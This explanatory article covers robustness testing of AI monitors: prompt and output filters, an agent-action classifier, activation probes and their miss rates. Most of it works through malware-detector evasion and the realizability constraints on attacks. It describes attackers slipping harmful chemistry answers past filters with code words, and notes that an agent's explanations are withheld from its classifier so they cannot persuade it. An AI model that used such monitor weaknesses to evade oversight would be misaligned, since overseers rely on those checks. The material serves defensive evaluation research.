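# Realistic constraints on adversarial inputs when evaluating the robustness of AI monitors

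## What does an AI monitor do, and what makes an attack on it realistic?

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations and flags harmful ones. AI companies run monitors alongside their language models because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved reliable against people who try to get around it. Those people also try to get around the monitors, and a robustness test measures how often they can succeed. The result changes if the tester counts altered inputs that would be useless to any attacker, or leaves out inputs that a real attacker would try.

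Malware detection researchers have dealt with this problem for years. Changing a malicious program to evade a detector is useless to its author if the program no longer works.

### Four kinds of monitor

The most familiar monitor is a prompt filter, a classifier that reads each user request before the main model answers and blocks harmful ones, such as a request for help with making a chemical weapon. An output filter reads the answer instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with both, in which the output filter checks the answer as the model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could get answers in which innocent words stood in for the names of chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless without the question. The paper's replacement filter reads the answer together with the prompt, and testers hired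 to attack it found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query.

Other monitors read an agent's actions. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands or editing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the riskier actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, before they run. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent tries to delete branches on the remote server, which the user may not have intended. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because the engineers did not want the agent to persuade it to approve an action.

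A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes for Google's Gemini models that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version takes the activations at one middle layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the products and averages the sums over the prompt. This adds very little computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

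### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most monitors give each input a suspicion score and flag inputs that score above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags, and the miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful inputs that it doesn't. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so whoever sets it has to weigh catching more attacks against raising more false alarms.

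Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 on false alarms over ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms over harmless questions about security. The probe they selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. When a language model had rewritten the attacks as narratives, the miss rate rose to 42.46%. Another of their probes missed only 3.94% of the rewritten attacks, but it flagged 43.97% of very long harmless prompts.

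To limit false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues first set the threshold of their combined prompt-and-answer classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system, which adds a probe, flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That figure includes both harmful and harmless traffic, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

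A detection rate also depends on which harmful inputs are tested. The Claude Code classifier, in the version that Anthropic first described, missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, with a false positive rate of 0.4%. In a later test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while paid human testers blocked 13.6% of them. Against attacks written by the research company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements, but Anthropic warns against reading that 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, report a probe that caught 98.5% of the harmful prompts in one dataset. They had excluded adversarial prompts from that dataset and kept only plainly worded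 ones, so the figure measures detection without an adversary.

Some common performance measures leave out the threshold. AUROC, for instance, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe meant to predict whether an agent would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in text the agent read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. The sample was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, but the probe clearly ranked cases well without being a useful alarm.

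Gao also shows why it matters what counts as an input. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%.

### Programs and their feature vectors

An evasion is a harmful input that the monitor passes as harmless. Malware detection is the easiest setting in which to see whether a given evasion could happen outside a laboratory. Many detectors first turn a program into a list of numbers, then work on those numbers instead of the program itself. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021), one common choice is how often the program calls the functions that Windows supplies.

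A hypothetical detector counts a program's calls to only three functions, which open a file, encrypt data and delete a file. A piece of ransomware, which locks its victim's files and demands money for them, calls each function 200 times. The detector receives the numbers (200, 200, 200) and flags the program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard vocabulary. The problem space is the set of real objects, here all programs. The feature space is the set of numerical representations, here all lists of three counts. The feature mapping is the function that turns an object into its representation, here the counting.

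A tester can now attack the detector in two ways. The quick way is to change the numbers in the feature space until the score falls below the threshold. Perhaps (200, 3, 200) passes, but a program that encrypts three times cannot lock 200 files one by one, so the ransomware has lost its payload, meaning its harmful function. Perhaps (200, −40, 200) passes too, but no program can make −40 calls. The slow way, which finds evasions an attacker could use, is to change the program itself, check that it still locks the files, and then run the detector on it.

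Going back from numbers to programs is hard because counting discards information. Two programs that make the same calls in a different order have the same counts but may do quite different things. Ling and colleagues add that even if a list of numbers evades the detector, the detector may still flag a program built to match that list. Images have much less of this problem, since almost any grid of permitted pixel values is a picture somebody could submit. This is a large part of why early work on adversarial inputs, which dealt mostly with images, could stay in the feature space.

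The same terms apply to language models. Pierazzi and colleagues' definition of features includes those a model computes internally, so for a probe, the prompt is the object and the activations are its features. A tester who edits activations directly has not shown that any prompt produces the edited activations.

A realizability constraint is a condition that an adversarial input must meet to exist, reach the monitor and still serve the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues group these constraints into four formal types. An attack is valid if it evades the monitor, keeps its payload and stays within the threat model, which is the tester's statement of who the attacker is and what goal, access and resources they have.

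### Robustness over a set of attacks

Robustness is always relative to a set of allowed attacks. For image classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (2020) defines as the fraction of data points that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in an allowed set. For a monitor, the corresponding measure is the share of harmful inputs that it flags under every attack in the allowed set. This set should include the unaltered input, so that a harmful input the monitor misses without any attack counts as a failure. The threshold for flagging also has to stay fixed, because a monitor that flags every input would get a perfect score but be useless.

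Robustness is a stricter measure than detection rate. Suppose a monitor is tested on 100 harmful inputs with ten variants each, and it misses exactly one variant of every input. Its detection rate over the 1,000 variants is 90%, but its robustness is zero because an attacker who may try all ten variants always has one that works.

Choosing the allowed set of texts takes judgement. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) lists several ways to measure how far a changed text is from the original, including the number of replaced tokens, the number of edits and the distance in meaning as measured by another model. A limit on each measure allows a different set of texts. Maloyan also notes that prompt injections, which plant new instructions in a model's input, need not be small changes under any of these measures. A test restricted to small changes can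 therefore exclude them.

Now compare the set of attacks that a test covers with the set of valid attacks, and suppose for the moment that the tester can try everything in the test set. Adding attacks to a set can only lower robustness or leave it alone, since an input that withstands the larger set also withstands the smaller one. The direction of the error follows:

- If the test covers every valid attack and some unreal ones besides, measured robustness is at or below the true value.
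- If the test covers only valid attacks and omits some, measured robustness is at or above the true value.
- If the test omits some valid attacks and includes some unreal ones, the error can go either way.

Feature-space tests are worth running because of the first case. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working attack on a program exists only if an attack on its features exists. So if no permitted change to the features evades the detector, no permitted change to the program does either. The proof assumes that the permitted feature values include those of every program the attacker could build. A tester who rules out too many changes to the features loses this guarantee and is in the third case.

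Let M be the share of harmful inputs that some valid attack gets past the monitor but no tested attack does. Let U be the share that some tested attack gets past the monitor but no valid attack does. The error, measured robustness minus true robustness, equals M − U.

In practice, testers don't try every possible attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that even for small changes to an image, checking every one is in general computationally intractable. Testers instead run a search algorithm and count an input as robust if the search fails. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the resulting figure is an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger search might succeed where this one failed. That bound applies only to the set of attacks under test.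 If the set includes unrealistic attacks, a weak search raises the figure while the unrealistic attacks lower it, so the figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness to valid attacks.

The search is even harder for text. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, studied paraphrases that fool a classifier of financial news. They show that the number of random candidates needed to cover the neighbourhood of a sentence grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which its wording can vary. Their experiment kept at most 40 paraphrases per sentence. They conclude that one successful paraphrase proves a weakness, but that a failed search proves little and should be reported with the search procedure.

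### A hypothetical test with 100 inputs

Suppose a monitor catches 100 out of 100 harmful inputs in their original form. A tester then looks for altered versions that evade it and finds them for 60 of the inputs, so the monitor's measured robustness is 40%.

Someone then checks the 60 evading versions and finds that 45 have lost their payload. They might be programs that no longer run, or prompts so garbled that no model could give a harmful answer to them. Rewriting can also turn a malicious prompt into a benign one, so when Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite attack prompts, they used a second model to verify that the responses were still harmful. That leaves 15 valid attacks, and counting only those gives 85%.

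That figure is still inaccurate, because the tester did not try every possible attack. Suppose untried attacks would evade the monitor on 20 of the 40 inputs where every tested attack failed, and no valid attack exists for the 45 inputs whose evading versions had lost their payload. Valid attacks then evade the monitor on 35 inputs in all, so true robustness is 65%.

| What counts as a success | Inputs evaded | Robustness |
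|---|---|---|
| Any evasion the test found | 60 | 40% |
| Valid attacks the test found | 15 | 85% |
| All valid attacks, tested or not | 35 | 65% |

Here M is 20% and U is 45%, so the first reported figure is 25 points too low. Discarding the broken attacks was right, and it moved the figure from 25 points too low to 20 points too high. The two errors can also cancel. If only 20 evading versions had lost their payload and the same 15 had stayed valid, the test would have reported the correct figure of 65% while still missing all 20 inputs that an attacker could exploit by other means.

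## What constraints did malware researchers place on adversarial inputs?

Pierazzi and colleagues found roughly 40 papers about malware among more than 1,600 on adversarial machine learning from a six-year period, and many of those 40 worked only in the feature space, without producing altered files. Researchers who did produce altered files each set their own conditions, which made their attacks hard to compare. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore defined a general set of constraints that an altered object should meet, proved two theorems about when feature-space results carry over to real objects, and tested the scheme on Android malware.

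### Why features don't convert back into programs

A detector uses a feature mapping φ to convert a program z into features x = φ(z). In a feature-space attack, the tester looks for a change δ such that the detector classifies x + δ as benign. A real attack also needs a program z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. Finding one is the inverse feature-mapping problem, which usually has no direct solution for software, as in the call-counting example.

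DREBIN, the Android malware detector that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked, discards even more information than a count would. It records only whether an app contains certain components, such as a particular web address or a permission to send text messages, with a 1 for present and a 0 for absent. A 1 for the text message permission doesn't show whom the app texts, or whether it ever sends a text.

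The features inside an image classifier don't determine a unique image either, but they are differentiable with respect to the pixels, so a tester can calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the classifier's score and adjust the pixels accordingly. A tester can't do this with a program, because altering one instruction may leave every feature unchanged, change several at once or stop the program from running. The tester has to alter the program, recompute its features and check the new score.

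### The four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack as a sequence of transformations T that turns one real object z into another, T(z). They call the sequence valid if T(z) meets four types of constraints, which they write together as Γ.

Available transformations are the changes an attacker can make automatically. For a digital image, the attacker may set each pixel to any whole number from 0 to 255. For a program, researchers often allow only additions, because removing code could destroy the payload.

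To preserve semantics, the altered program must behave like the original in the respects that matter to the attacker. No algorithm can decide whether any two given programs behave alike, so the definition relies on a set of tests Υ. The original program z and the altered program T(z) count as equivalent if both pass every test τ in Υ. If the only test is whether an app opens, an app that has lost its malicious function can still pass. Methods for confirming that semantics were preserved varied widely among the attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues reviewed. One group altered malicious PDF files and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing malware, to confirm that their malicious network activity had survived. Other groups argued that the payload must be intact because of how they had built their changes.

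An adversarial object is plausible if a person inspecting it would think it was genuine. The tests for plausibility, Π, are mostly manual. Researchers who disguised the authorship of source code asked developers whether the result looked human-written, while researchers working with PDFs only required that a PDF reader could open the file.

Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives ordinary clean-up steps that involve no machine learning, such as compressing an image or deleting code that never runs. Formally, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every step A in a set Λ, so no step changes the altered object T(z). According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an earlier attack on Android detectors fails this condition. It only added entries to an app's manifest, the file in which the app declares its components and permissions. Nothing in the app used the new entries, so a defender could find and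 remove them. Their own use of the condition is looser than the equation, since they describe an attack on speech recognition as robust to MP3 compression, which does change the audio. Their extended version of the paper, published in 2025, replaces this constraint with "absent artifacts". In the original paper, artifacts are traces of the alteration that ordinary program analysis could detect.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) keep two of the four constraints: the attacker must be able to make the changes, and the app must still behave as intended. They argue against strictly requiring the other two, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing. They point out that malware has to get past the detector, that fooling a human analyst is a different goal, and that nobody had asked analysts whether the supposedly plausible apps looked genuine. As for preprocessing, they write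 that no machine-learning malware detector yet includes the clean-up steps in question, and that reliably finding code that never runs is hard.

According to Pierazzi and colleagues, antivirus companies often flag programs just because their code has been obfuscated, or made hard to read. An alteration that looks odd can therefore fail in practice even if it gets past the machine-learning detector. The right constraints for a test depend on the defences around the detector. If a company runs no clean-up step, a test that requires attacks to survive one leaves out attacks that would work against that company today. But if the company could easily add the step, the weakness those attacks reveal may not last.

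### Side-effect features

Meeting the constraints usually changes more features than the tester wanted. Suppose a detector checks an app for three components, adds up the weights of those it finds, and flags the app if the total is above zero. The weights are 3 for a connection to a suspicious server, −4 for a map screen and 2 for a request for the user's location. A malicious app contains only the server connection, so x = (1, 0, 0) and its score is 3. In the feature space, adding the map screen is the change δ = (0, 1, 0), which lowers the score to −1, so the app passes.

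But a working map screen in this example needs the user's location. The real app has the features (1, 1, 1) and a score of 1, so the detector still flags it. The extra change η = (0, 0, 1) is what Pierazzi and colleagues call a side-effect feature vector, and in general

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

If the location request had carried a weight of −2 instead, the side effect would have helped the attacker. The paper describes one case in which side effects can never improve on the feature-space result: when the tester has already found the lowest score that any permitted feature change can reach. A real program can't score lower, because its features must also be permitted. But if the tester stopped as soon as the score crossed the threshold, the real program may end up on either side of it.

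Side effects are hard to predict because the same added code can have different side effects in different apps. Scano and colleagues measured the prediction error when they repeated the Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. Before altering an app, the attack software estimated that it would change 5.0 features on average to evade DREBIN, but the finished apps differed from the originals in 20.7 features on average. For a hardened version of DREBIN called Sec-SVM, the estimate was 13.3 and the actual number was 26.6.

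### What the two theorems allow an evaluator to conclude

Let Ω be the set of feature changes that a tester permits. In the theory, the real constraints Γ determine Ω, so Ω should include every feature change that a valid alteration can produce. Ω may also include changes that no valid alteration can produce, because some real constraints, such as a limit on file size, may have no counterpart among the features.

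The first theorem gives a necessary condition for a real attack:

If some valid T makes the detector pass T(z), then some δ in Ω makes it pass x + δ.

The theorem holds because a real attack T changes the original features x by δ = φ(T(z)) − x, which includes any side effects. Since T is valid, δ is in Ω, and by assumption the detector lets it through. Feature-space tests are therefore worth running, because if no perturbation in Ω evades the detector, no valid attack does either.

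Researchers often cap the number of features that an attack may change, which makes Ω too small and so loses the guarantee. A cap makes sense for images, where limiting the size of the change keeps the picture recognisable. In the manifest study, the cap was 20 features, but the working apps that Scano and colleagues built with the older attack changed more than 20 on average. A test with that cap would leave out many of these apps, so failing to find an attack under it would prove nothing about them.

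The second theorem gives a sufficient condition:

A real attack exists if two conditions hold. First, some feature change δ in the allowed set Ω makes the detector pass x + δ. Second, for every δ in Ω, a valid transformation T of the program z produces those features, so that φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

Here the attacker can realise every permitted feature change exactly, with η = 0. Images come close to this, since an attacker can set each pixel independently. This condition is stricter than necessary for an attack to exist, because one realisable change that evades the detector would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues require every permitted change to be realisable because the attacker may not know in advance which changes have a real counterpart.

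An evaluator can therefore report a feature-space evasion as a real one only after showing that the attacker can make the corresponding change. The paper adds that this can be possible for some features and not others, in which case an evasion that uses only the realisable features still carries over. For most software, the necessary condition holds but the sufficient condition does not, so a feature-space evasion shows only that the features don't rule out a real attack, and somebody still has to build it.

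The size of this gap depends a lot on the attacker's tools. Using an attack that makes much finer changes to an app, Scano and colleagues evaded DREBIN by changing 1.0 features on average and Sec-SVM by changing 6.2. A pure feature-space attack, which did not have to produce a working app, needed the same average number of changes. In a sample of 50 of their altered apps, 46 kept their original behaviour.

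### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, including 17,625 malicious ones. They trained two malware detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM, on two thirds of the apps and kept the rest for testing. DREBIN gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features an app contains. Sec-SVM caps the size of the weights so that no small group of features decides the result and an attacker has to change more features.

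The attacker in the threat model knew everything about the detector, including its training data and weights, but could alter malware only by adding code taken from benign apps. The researchers attacked only malware that the detector had caught unaltered. Of the 5,952 malicious test apps, DREBIN caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, caught 4,108. Sec-SVM therefore missed 31% of the malware before any attack, against about 10% for DREBIN. The researchers attribute part of Sec-SVM's weaker performance to the defence itself and part to minor problems in training their version of it.

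Against both detectors, every altered app that the software managed to produce evaded detection. Adding the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than 2,000. The 100% figure leaves out apps for which the software failed with an error, and there were quite a few of these:

| Detector | Aim of the attack | Apps altered without a tool error |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Just cross the threshold | 89.5% |
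| DREBIN | Score well within the benign range | 85.0% |
| Sec-SVM | Just cross the threshold | 80.4% |
| Sec-SVM | Score well within the benign range | 73.3% |

Since all the completed apps evaded detection, the last column is also the attack success rate if tool errors count as failed attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues exclude these errors because they come from bugs in a research prototype, which a determined attacker could fix. Excluding them is reasonable if the question is whether evasive apps can exist. But the errors were more common where the attack had to add more to the app, so Sec-SVM did keep this particular attacker from building some apps.

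The researchers also checked whether the altered apps still worked. They designed the additions to leave the malicious behaviour unchanged, and they installed and ran the apps on an emulator, a simulated phone. They describe this as a smoke test, a quick check that nothing is fundamentally broken, because it could not explore every path through an app.

Scano and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 malicious apps and at first got much worse results. The original software built only 4 altered apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM. The cause was an incompatibility between two of its components, and after they fixed it, the attack produced an evading app every time. All 100 apps they checked passed a smoke test, meaning they could be rebuilt and installed. But none of the 50 they ran on a real phone worked, because Android rejected some of the added code at start-up. After a further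 fix all 50 ran, and 32 still made the same monitored calls to Android's functions as the original apps (the paper's table gives 32, but its text gives 38).

If 32 is correct, about 64% of attacks both evade DREBIN or Sec-SVM and keep their behaviour, even after two repairs. The retest used a phone running Android 11, while the original study used an emulator, so the retest does not establish how many of the original apps worked in 2020. An app could also fail the comparison of calls and still do harm. Even so, successful installation does not show that an attack works, because all 50 apps that failed to run had installed without trouble.

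Pierazzi and colleagues also conclude from the experiment that counting changed features had overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness. Sec-SVM's designers had judged it by the number of features an attacker must change, and Pierazzi and colleagues confirm that evading it takes more changed features than evading DREBIN. But an attacker who adds a piece of benign code gets many features at once, so the number of features is a poor guide to the effort involved. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded DREBIN in size and similar statistics, and most were within the normal range for benign apps.

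### Detectors whose score cannot fall

The Android attack worked by adding benign code until the score dropped below the threshold. A monotonic detector prevents this because adding content can never lower its score, so a malicious app that it flags stays flagged however much benign code is added. Most robustness guarantees cover only small changes, so they are of little use against malware authors, who don't mind doubling a file's size.

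*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the two conditions that the guarantee requires. No transformation available to the attacker can lower any feature, and the classifier's score must never fall when a feature rises. Then if a program scores at or above the threshold, so does every program that the attacker can make from it using those transformations.

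The guarantee therefore depends on which changes the attacker can make. An attacker who can delete or rewrite code as well as add it may lower some features, and the score with them. Even additions alone can lower some features. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes the proportions of different bytes in a program's readable text. An attacker can reduce one byte's share without removing any text by adding text made of other bytes.

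Gimenez and colleagues therefore hand-picked 40 features that are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections in a file. They assumed an attacker without the malware's source code, which fits criminals who rent finished malware better than those who write it. They ran eight published attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. In the results below, robustness is the share of those programs for which every attack failed.

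| Model | AUROC, 40 chosen features | Robustness, 40 chosen features | AUROC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

On the EMBER features, the monotonic models were no more robust than the ordinary ones, as expected when the attacker can lower feature values. On the chosen features, they were never evaded, but they became much worse at telling malware from harmless software. Their AUROC was 69%, which means they scored the harmless program above the malicious one in nearly a third of pairs.

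The ordinary models did almost as well on the chosen features, but without any guarantee of robustness. Only 2 of the 200 programs evaded the ordinary gradient-boosted trees. Gimenez and colleagues prefer a random forest, another ordinary model, which had an AUROC of 94.6% and a robustness of 98.5%. Whether it is the better choice depends on how well eight attacks with a one-minute limit measure robustness. A longer or better search could lower the ordinary models' robustness figures, but the monotonic models' 100% would hold as long as the attacker uses only the assumed transformations.

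Monotonic detectors lose some accuracy because reassuring evidence cannot offset suspicious evidence. An ordinary detector might pass a backup program that encrypts files because the program also contains code typical of legitimate software. A monotonic detector cannot count that code in the program's favour, so it either raises a false alarm or needs a higher threshold, which lets more malware through. According to Pierazzi and colleagues' summary of a 2018 study of monotonic detectors for Windows malware, the detection rate fell by 13% on average and false positives were high. The guarantee also covers only malware that the detector flags in the first place, so a lower detection rate leaves more malware outside it.

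Gimenez and colleagues prove, however, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a processing step on the features followed by a monotonic classifier, with the same decisions. A monotonic classifier can therefore be as accurate as any robust detector if it has the right features, and the difficulty lies in finding them. For example, an attacker who can replace one Windows function with an equivalent one can lower the count of calls to the original function, but not the combined count for the two functions.

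Their system ERDALT tries to learn such combinations from examples of attacks. On the EMBER features, it reached an AUROC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%, compared with 87.4% and 71.5% for the monotonic neural network without the learned step. ERDALT has its own robustness guarantee, but only if its training covers every change to the features that the attacker can cause. The authors trained it on 1,033 adversarial programs and claim only empirical robustness.

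## Do feature-space tests predict resistance to working attacks?

Working attacks on malware detectors are slow to run. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed one that alters a Windows program and runs it to check that it still works. It took 45.3 seconds per adversarial example, compared with 0.002 seconds for a standard feature-space attack. This difference is a strong reason to use feature-space attacks when testing or hardening a detector requires thousands of adversarial examples.

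The guarantee in Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem applies only to a detector that withstands every permitted feature change, which developers rarely achieve. They usually harden a detector until one particular feature-space attack no longer succeeds. Several research groups have therefore hardened detectors on feature-space attacks and then tested them against working attacks.

### PDF detectors hardened in two ways

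*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) used four detectors of malicious PDF files. Two are based on a file's structure. SL2013 records which of 6,087 common paths through the file's object tree are present, and Hidost merges similar paths into 961 features. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which has 135 features describing a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. One version keeps the numerical values and the other records only whether each value is zero.

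The working attack was EvadeML, a program that alters real PDF files, uses the detector's score as a guide, and runs the results in a sandbox to check that they still behave maliciously. The feature-space attack changes the numbers directly. It looks for a feature vector x that minimises

Q(x) = f(x) + λ c(x_M, x),

where f(x) is the detector's suspicion score, x_M is the feature vector of the original malicious file, and c is the squared distance between the two vectors. The parameter λ sets the price of making changes, so a smaller λ allows bigger ones. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a PDF with the features x exists or does any harm.

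For each attack, the researchers hardened the detectors by running the attack on malicious training files, adding the resulting feature vectors to the training data as malware, retraining the detector and repeating. EvadeML is slow, so they gave it only 40 training files. They then ran EvadeML from scratch against every hardened detector, starting from 100 other malicious files. Robustness in the table is the share of those 100 files for which EvadeML failed.

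| Detector | No hardening | Feature-space hardening | Hardening on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical values | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate, zero or non-zero | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Feature-space hardening helped the two structural detectors a lot but left both far from fully robust. EvadeML still got 38 of the 100 files past SL2013. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the feature-space attack was penalized for every change and so explored only some of the changes possible in a real file. Hardening against a more permissive attack, with λ cut from 0.05 to 0.005, made SL2013 only slightly more robust and noticeably worse at classifying ordinary files.

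For the numerical version of PDFRate, hardening on feature-space attacks gave slightly better resistance than hardening on EvadeML. However, it lowered AUROC on ordinary files to just under 99%, compared with over 99.99% with EvadeML, and most of the loss was at low false positive rates, where a deployed detector would have to operate. The researchers were surprised that discarding the exact values, as the zero-or-non-zero version does, was enough to resist all 100 attacks without any hardening.

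The 16% for SL2013 corrects an earlier result. The study that introduced EvadeML had reported 0%, meaning that every attack succeeded. Tong and colleagues traced this to a flaw in EvadeML's feature extraction, which made the evaluation use the wrong feature vectors. With the flaw fixed, the attack failed on 16 of the 100 files. A sandbox can't reveal such an error because it checks what a file does, not which numbers the detector receives.

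Feature-space robustness and robustness to working attacks are thus separate measurements, and at least one competition has a track for each. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes this contest, which is for Android malware detectors. To qualify for either track, a detector must flag no more than 1% of benign apps. The feature-space track measures detection after 0, 25, 50 and 100 feature changes, while the other track uses altered malware with at most 100 changed features.

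### Conserved features

A feature-space attack can evade SL2013 by deleting the features that correspond to the malicious script, but in a real file this would remove the payload. Tong and colleagues therefore looked for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without destroying the malicious function. One example is the path to a script that runs when somebody opens the file.

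To find the conserved features, the researchers removed each object from a malicious PDF in turn and ran what was left in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, they put a harmless object in the same place and tested the file again. A feature counted as conserved for that file if the behaviour was absent both times. They then combined the results from many files into one list per detector, with 8 features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the zero-or-non-zero version of PDFRate.

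They repeated the feature-space hardening with one extra rule, that the attack must leave the conserved features alone:

x_i = x_M,i for every conserved feature i.

SL2013's robustness to EvadeML rose from 62% to 87%, and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. For SL2013, preventing the attack used in training from changing 8 of the 6,087 features closed about three quarters of the robustness gap between hardening that takes little compute and hardening that takes much more. The new detectors also did better on ordinary files than those hardened without this restriction, probably because the unrestricted attack produces vectors with no trace of a payload, and training a detector to call these malicious teaches it to flag harmless files.

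Ordinary statistics would not have found the same features. Of the 8 features that a standard method picked as most useful for telling malicious files from benign ones, only 3 were conserved. Many features that predict malware well, such as a missing author name, reflect the attacker's laziness and are easy to change. An expert would probably suggest protecting only the features that involve JavaScript, but this took SL2013 to 100% and Hidost to just 53%, lower than with no protected features.

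Conserved features don't make a good detector by themselves. A version of SL2013 that used only its 8 conserved features withstood EvadeML every time, but with the threshold set to flag 4% of benign files, it missed 11% of unaltered malicious ones.

### Attacks that were absent from training

Hardening on EvadeML looks like the better method in most of the table above, where EvadeML is also the test attack. Tong and colleagues also tried five other attacks. Against one of them, MalGAN, most of the detectors that had been almost immune to EvadeML had 0% robustness, while the detectors hardened in the feature space with conserved features had 100%.

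MalGAN did not produce actual PDF files, however. The researchers count it as realizable because it only adds features, which an attacker could do by adding objects to a file. Attacks with real files showed a similar pattern. One attack hides malicious scripts inside benign PDFs. Using files that the researchers had checked in a sandbox, it defeated most of the EvadeML-hardened detectors. Another exploited a fault in how PDFRate extracts features and could disguise even conserved features. It reduced the robustness of the EvadeML-hardened numerical version to about 30%, while the version hardened in the feature space stayed at 100%.

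So realistic training examples were not enough. EvadeML's examples came from a single search method and 40 starting files, and a detector can learn to recognise patterns specific to one method. The feature-space attack produces many impossible files, but it can change any feature except the conserved ones, so its examples probably cover more of what other attackers might do.

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, repeated the comparison on Android, again with 40 malicious apps for hardening and 100 for testing. One of their working attacks disguises an app's permission requests. DREBIN, the detector from Pierazzi and colleagues' experiment, caught 42 of the 100 altered apps before any hardening. It caught 53 and 55 after hardening on two different feature-space attacks, and 88 after hardening on the working attack. A neural network with the same features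 caught 61 before hardening, 88 after hardening on the working attack, and only 50 after hardening on one of the feature-space attacks. Against an attack that encrypts text in the app's code, the network caught 83 or 84 apps with any of the hardening methods or none.

Berger and colleagues also found that hardening a detector on one working attack could help against others, contrary to the PDF results. Their attackers knew which features the detector used but had no other access to it, so they made the same kinds of change however it responded. EvadeML, by contrast, searches anew against each hardened detector. The Android result is therefore weaker evidence of general robustness, because a detector that recognises several fixed kinds of alteration may still fail against an attacker who can adjust.

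### Text, botnet traffic and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared realistic and unrealistic hardening in text classification, botnet detection and Windows malware detection. The text classifiers judged film reviews, offensive tweets and news stories. The unrealistic attack on them introduced misspellings, and the realistic ones, TextFooler and PWWS, replaced words with synonyms. The botnet detectors looked for traffic from networks of hijacked computers in three datasets. The unrealistic attack on them was PGD, a standard method that follows the classifier's gradient regardless of what the features mean. The realistic attack, FENCE, kept related features consistent. For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which alters programs and runs them in a sandbox.

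The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack. The unrealistic examples are misspellings for text and PGD for the other two fields.

| Task and realistic attack | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| News, TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
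| Botnet traffic (Neris), FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot), FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
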